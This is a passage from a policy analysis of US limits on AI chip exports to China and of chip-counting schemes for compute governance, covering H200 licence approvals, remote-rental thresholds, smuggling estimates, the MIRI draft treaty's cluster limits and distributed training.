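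The 85% is the least certain of these numbers. CNAS derived it from the American share of the world's AI computing power outside China in early 2025, which is not the same as the share of H200 sales. Changing it by ten percentage points changes the H200 cap by 100,000 chips.

The combined TPP of 890,000 H200s is about 14.1 billion, 18 times what the diffusion framework would have allotted to India or Poland for three years. CNAS estimated that this was about twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026 and close to all the computing power OpenAI was using worldwide in late 2025.

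### Arguments over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it imposed the conditions to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to stop Chinese orders from taking factory capacity that American customers needed. Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia and White House officials, argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that selling to them would keep Chinese developers using American hardware and software.

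At a House hearing that month, lawmakers and expert witnesses disputed that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned against giving it more access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". A Chinese buyer can pass chips to someone else once the chips are in China. The rule also relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen their cloud customers, although Chinese law requires these companies to assist the military and security services.

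CNAS also objected to the promise that exports would not delay American orders, because the H200 uses the same 4-nanometre process and advanced packaging at TSMC as Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its advanced capacity was about three times supply, and SK Hynix had already sold all the HBM it would make in 2026.

One can roughly estimate what the United States would give up. An H200 has one large logic die and six stacks of HBM, while a B200 has two dies of about the same size and eight stacks.

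- If logic dies are the bottleneck, 850,000 H200s take the place of 425,000 B200s.
- If HBM is the bottleneck, they take the place of about 640,000.

At a TPP of 36,000 per B200, supplying China with 13.5 billion TPP of H200s would mean forgoing 15 to 23 billion TPP of B200s. This estimate assumes that suppliers would otherwise use all the H200 capacity for B200s. H200s that Nvidia already had in stock would not displace any B200s.

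Read literally, the rule bars exports that cause "any delay" to American orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips. With supply this tight, almost no new production could meet that requirement. Officials approved large sales anyway, so they presumably accepted a looser standard.

### Many approvals, few deliveries

The best figures on licences come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), released on 19 November 2026. It reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia and AMD, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

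The approved number is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, and applicants had requested almost four times as much. The match may be a coincidence, but it would also make sense if officials had approved applications until they reached the limit.

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Together they account for 31% of the total, and all four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements.

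Most of these chips had not reached Chinese data centres by mid-November. In January, according to CNAS, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s were not permitted to enter, while the government told technology companies to avoid buying them "unless necessary". Reuters found no deliveries by May. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

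China began to admit a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough electricity to run them.

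By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. At 700 watts each, the chips in Hong Kong alone would draw 420 megawatts. They probably already count towards the American cap, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

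According to the same report, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would cost $18 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

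Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Even if ten Chinese companies had 10,000 H200s each, they would have less than an eighth of what the cap allows.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The 50% cap counts only chips exported to China and Macau. A Chinese developer could rent any number of Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Japan, including Blackwells, without using up any of the cap. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was examining how Chinese companies did this legally, after the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew attention to the practice.

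The November 2026 rule addresses these rentals with its threshold of 12 million TPP for each data centre's Chinese and other D:5 customers:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s or H200s

That is about 300 Blackwell chips, or just over four NVL72 racks. It is less than half of what the diffusion framework would have let a single small buyer import each year.

Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold also applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. This closes the most obvious way around a limit on single sites, which is to split the chips between several. The rule also covers a change of use after delivery, so an operator that bought chips to serve local customers may need a licence before renting them to Chinese customers.

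The rule counts unlinked data centres separately. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H200s at each of 20 such sites, or 14,000 chips in total, without exceeding the threshold at any of them, provided that no site had other customers from D:5 countries. The company could not easily train one large model on these chips without linking the sites, but it could serve a finished model from all 20. The rule covers only chips in 3A090 and computers containing them, so a data centre full of H20s would not need a licence under it.

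Operators that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or may face restrictions on future exports. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of SemiAnalysis's research. The firm has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, and thinks Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas.

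BIS said the rule brings remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to restrict sales to China by law, so that an administration cannot loosen the limits on its own. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, less than a week after the H200 rule took effect. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the bill would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and, in its version at the time, would ban Blackwell sales for two years. Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill would also write the licence requirement for certain chips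 into law, and that the White House opposed it.

The bill would give Congress a say over large sales but would not set a fixed total to measure them against. With 879,000 chips spread over many licences, members would have to add up the approvals themselves to see how much computing power China was getting.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved the Chip Security Act, which supporters hope will make it harder to divert exported chips to the Chinese military. The act would help officials enforce quantity caps too, because a cap is hard to enforce if they cannot tell where the chips are.

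### Counting chips and checking chips

An official can enforce a per-chip threshold using the chip's datasheet, but a quantity cap requires a running total of past sales. How hard that total is to calculate depends on the cap's design. Under the diffusion framework, BIS could have subtracted the computing power in each new licence from a country's allowance of 790 million TPP. The 50% cap also depends on American sales, which even Nvidia may not know exactly, because it sells many chips through server makers and an American company may install its servers in another country.

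Caps are easier to administer because two companies make the chips that matter most. BIS also expected the January rule to add only about 100 licence applications a year.

Smuggling is harder to detect under a quantity cap. When BIS refused all H200 sales to China, an H200 in a Beijing data centre was strong evidence that someone had broken the law. Now the chip may be licensed, and an investigator needs its serial number and sales history to tell. CNAS recommends requiring technology that verifies a chip's location, and Nvidia has reportedly begun to develop it. Legal sales could reduce smuggling by making it less profitable, but only if the Chinese government lets in enough legal chips.

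Smuggled chips do not count toward the official total. According to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, more than the 850,000 H200s that CNAS thought the cap would permit. The summary does not explain how SemiAnalysis made its estimate. If the true figure is at least half as large, China has obtained far more American computing power through smuggling than through the licences that the cap limits.

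Rented chips are easier to count than smuggled ones because the data centre bills for them. But the operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered elsewhere. The amount rented can also change daily, whereas an exporter needs to count each physical chip only once. To apply a threshold of 758 H100s, the operator therefore has to monitor rentals continuously, and BIS has to rely on what the operator reports.

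## What aggregation means for counting chips

Any limit on total computing power, whether for a cluster, a cloud customer or a country, depends on someone counting chips. Some researchers want governments to track most of the world's AI chips, which they hope would expose smuggling and let governments slow or stop AI development if it became too dangerous. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The coalition would also monitor every cluster more powerful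 than 16 H100s.

### Why chips are countable

The 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* made the basic argument that anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model, but chips are physical objects that governments can detect, measure and withhold, and very few companies can make them. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold.

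Counting chips works better for limiting the training of AI models than for limiting their use. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model can run on a few.

A count also has to be nearly complete, because the danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a registry that missed 1% of them would leave 200,000 uncounted. Someone who gathered those chips in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days at 40% utilisation.

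### What a registry, a location check and an inspection record

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit and move them into declared facilities. Its registry would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and keep using them.

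A registry can also record how the chips are used. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes that holders of AI hardware report how much computation they perform, first to a national agency and later to an international one as well. This would measure training runs more directly than a chip count, but inspectors would have to trust the meter inside each chip.

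In the location check that IFP recommends, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shanghai and back, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 5 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai.

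The method cannot show whether chips are in one building or in several nearby ones, so it helps more against smuggling than against oversized clusters. Smugglers could evade it by keeping the chips offline, so Barnett wants chips that stop working unless they keep confirming their location.

The Chip Security Act does not specify how chips must be tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips. The representatives never put this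 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would have the Commerce Department choose the method and impose it within a year. In the LessWrong forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text mentions only "periodic" audits. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips out or bring borrowed ones in.

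Inspectors can match serial numbers against the registry, but they also need to know whether the chips are training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues think finding this out requires physical access for now. They cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report their own use securely, even when a government is covertly trying to defeat them. Scher and colleagues know of no significant progress since that estimate.

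### Converting to H100-equivalents

A registry that lists a million H20s and a million Blackwell chips has to express them in a common unit before anyone can compare them with a limit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,824. (The figure of 15,832 used earlier comes from the H100's 8-bit speed, which Nvidia rounds differently.)

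A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s by TPP but about 1.19 million by memory bandwidth, eight times as many. TPP is the better guide to training performance, while bandwidth is the better guide to performance in generating text. IFP's estimate that an H20 is 20% faster than an H100 at inference agrees closely with the bandwidth figure. Memory size determines how large a model the chips can hold and how many users they can serve at once.

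| One chip, in H100-equivalents | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | By memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The choice of measure matters most for the H20, because Nvidia reduced only the property that the export rules measured. It hardly matters for Blackwell chips and gaming cards.

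The measures also diverge for ordinary chips over longer periods. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years while memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. If both trends continued for five years, a new chip would count as about 11 of today's by speed and 3 by bandwidth.

The count also depends on the number format. By TPP, Nvidia's B300 equals 3.8 H100s because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic, but only about 2.3 at 16 bits. MIRI's two definitions of the unit, which give the same result for an H100, give different results for the B300.

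It is safest for a registry to record the model and number of chips, as the MIRI draft requires, and convert them to H100-equivalents only when needed. If officials store only the converted total, they cannot later work out how much text the chips could generate.

### Where the count starts

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act covered chips in entry 3A090 and computers in 4A090. A list built on those entries would have the same gap as the export thresholds and would omit the million H20s.

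The MIRI draft avoids this by adding up all the AI chips in a cluster, however weak each one is. Monitoring applies if the total exceeds 16 H100-equivalents of TPP or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the memory of 16 H100s. The next table gives the smallest number of chips that would exceed each limit.

| Chip | TPP limit | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 |
| H20 | 107 | 14 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 11 |
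| Blackwell chip in a GB200 | 7 | 7 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |

Under the TPP limit alone, someone could run 106 H20s unmonitored and reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in two years at 50% utilisation. The memory limit allows only 13, which would take more than 16 years. Those 13 chips can read their memory about as fast as 16 H100s can, so the limit is also about equally strict on the two chips for generating text.

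Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 as a compromise, because a lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty requires approval for a training run, and two years to reach the level at which it bans training. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many.

Even this limit covers some consumer hardware. Forty-eight RTX 4090s exceed it and would cost about $77,000 at their launch price of $1,599 each. The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are "physically co-located", so a large gaming café could count as a cluster. The treaty leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt gaming cards, but developers have begun to train models on these cards too.

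The limit also does little to stop people from running models. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits in the memory of a cluster that nobody has to declare.

### Training across many sites

A developer who wants to stay below a cluster limit can spread one training run over many small sites. DiLoCo and similar methods make this practical because the sites need to exchange data only occasionally. Ansari compares the tactic to money launderers splitting a large deposit into small ones to avoid reports to the authorities.

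Independent groups have used such methods to train models over ordinary internet connections:

| Model | Parameters | Participants | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved in advance | Completed on 1 trillion tokens |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved in advance | Still training in early 2026 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Open to anyone | Broadly matches centrally trained models of its size |
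| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Open to anyone, mostly consumer chips | 63% of a central cluster's efficiency |

The comparison of the first three comes from *Covenant-72B* (2026), which describes its own run as much larger than earlier ones of this kind. The run is still small by frontier standards. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 2.3 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ operations, and leading developers were using a hundred times that much computation by 2025.

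Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report the efficiency loss most clearly, in *Agora*. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, processing about 170,000 tokens a second on 330 contributor nodes that joined and left freely. The pooled chips had the combined rated speed of 41 H100s but did the work of about 26 H100s in one data centre. At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take 3.6 years.

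The method matters more than the size of the run. With DiLoCo, each site normally holds a full copy of the model. Training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes restricts the model to about 80 billion parameters. Scher and colleagues included the limit for this reason, and Barnett suggests it might be enough to contain distributed training.

Pluralis, however, divided its model into seven groups of layers and gave each worker only one group. Passing results between groups would normally overload an internet connection, so the software compresses them about a hundredfold. Each group's share of the training state is roughly 20 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card. Nobody has yet shown that the technique works for much larger models, but if it does, a memory limit on each site will no longer limit the size of the model.

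Google is developing distributed training to limit the delays that breakdowns cause. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system that divides chips into separate groups so that a failure stops only one group. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, an ordinary run that could drop faulty sections spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for a run split into 16 groups. The real experiments used thousands of chips at most, and the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Large companies will probably keep improving these methods for reliability, whether or not anyone wants to evade a limit.

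A company trying to evade the MIRI limit might split the work across sites with 16 H100s each, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. If splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency, 25 sites could perform 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If they lost as much efficiency as Pluralis did, the company would need 39 sites, with about $20 million worth of chips in total. It could plausibly hide an operation of that size. A run of 10²⁶ operations in six months would take about 640 sites and more than 10,000 H100s, and the purchases alone would be hard to conceal.

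The draft treaty forbids both, because it treats chips as one cluster if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together", at any distance. Inspectors would still have to find the connection. Ansari notes that INTELLECT-1's sites combined their results only once every 38 minutes. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at one byte each, the traffic would average about 35 megabits a second, less than many home connections can carry. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise them.

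### Chips that never cross a border

An American registry of exports would not include the chips that Huawei sells in China. Published estimates of their number for 2026 range from 600,000 to a few million. The registry would also list smuggled chips in the wrong country. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 100,000 chips, which the registry might still list in Malaysia.

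A treaty could start the count at the factory instead. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the production of its logic dies and memory through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared data centre. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty would cover Huawei and SMIC as well as Nvidia and TSMC, but only if China agreed.

Taiwan is a particular problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to its nuclear facilities, which international inspectors visit under a three-way agreement with the United States even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

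### How visible is a large cluster of weak chips?

Even without a complete registry, governments can look for the buildings and power supplies that large numbers of chips need. Scher and colleagues judge, without having tested it, that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, that those with 10,000 probably are too, and that finding sites becomes quite difficult below 100. They are unsure about sites with 1,000.

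A training cluster built from weaker chips is easier to detect. The table gives estimates of what it takes to match the TPP of 100,000 H100s. The estimates are based on four eight-chip servers per rack for the Nvidia chips and CloudMatrix systems for the 910C. Site power includes servers and cooling, at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 0.9 per H20 and 1.9 per 910C.

| | H100 | Ascend 910C | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
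| Chips | 100,000 | 127,000 | 669,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory (petabytes) | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Racks | 3,100 | 5,300 | 20,900 |
| Site power (megawatts) | 140 | 240 | 600 |

The H20 cluster would draw more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the rack spacing IFP used for its supercomputer estimate, the computer halls alone would cover about 50,000 square metres, or seven football pitches. Satellites could detect the construction, the substations and the heat from the cooling equipment. Memory manufacturers would also notice an order eight times as large as the one for the H100 cluster.

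Generating text, by contrast, takes fewer H20s than H100s. About 84,000 H20s match the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s, and they would need roughly 75 megawatts instead of 140. An analyst who assumed the H20 site held H100s and estimated its capacity from its power supply would underestimate its text output by about half.

The owner could also divide the 669,000 H20s among 100 buildings. Each building would have the TPP of 1,000 H100s, the size about which Scher and colleagues are unsure, and would draw about 6 megawatts. From outside, each would look much like an ordinary cloud data centre or a cryptocurrency mine. To stay under the treaty's memory limit, the owner would need more than 51,000 sites. Sales records, electricity bills and informants would probably reveal such a scheme long before satellites did.

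Barnett wants governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies, whose chips are easy to monitor. Small buyers would still get computing power, but fewer chips would end up in buildings that nobody monitors.

### Falling computing needs

A fixed limit also weakens over time because developers find ways to get the same results with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to 0.6 H100s, or less than two RTX 4090s, after three years to remain equally strict. At the highest rate, it would have to drop below a single RTX 4090 within a year.

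This is why the MIRI treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, probably its most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that without them the limits on chips would stop working. Aguirre's proposal would let the international agency lower its limit on computation as algorithms improve, but that works only until the limit reaches hardware that ordinary people own.

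Running a model of a given quality is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. They tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and about 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

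Both estimates measure the cost of running models, not the number of chips needed to train one. Prices also fall when companies accept lower margins or hardware gets cheaper, and a count in H100-equivalents already allows for faster hardware. Roodman and Bye say AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing. If they are comparing growth rates, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of about 8.5 for better models and software and lower margins.

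If most of that factor comes from models and software, the 758 H100s that a data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence could do work a year later that previously took several thousand. The allowance would have to shrink every year to keep the amount of useful work constant.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the count. A treaty meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous model has to lower its limits as methods improve. Export controls meant to preserve an American lead are less affected, because both countries can use most published improvements and the ratio between their totals stays the same. The country with fewer chips can still reach any given level of ability, but later.
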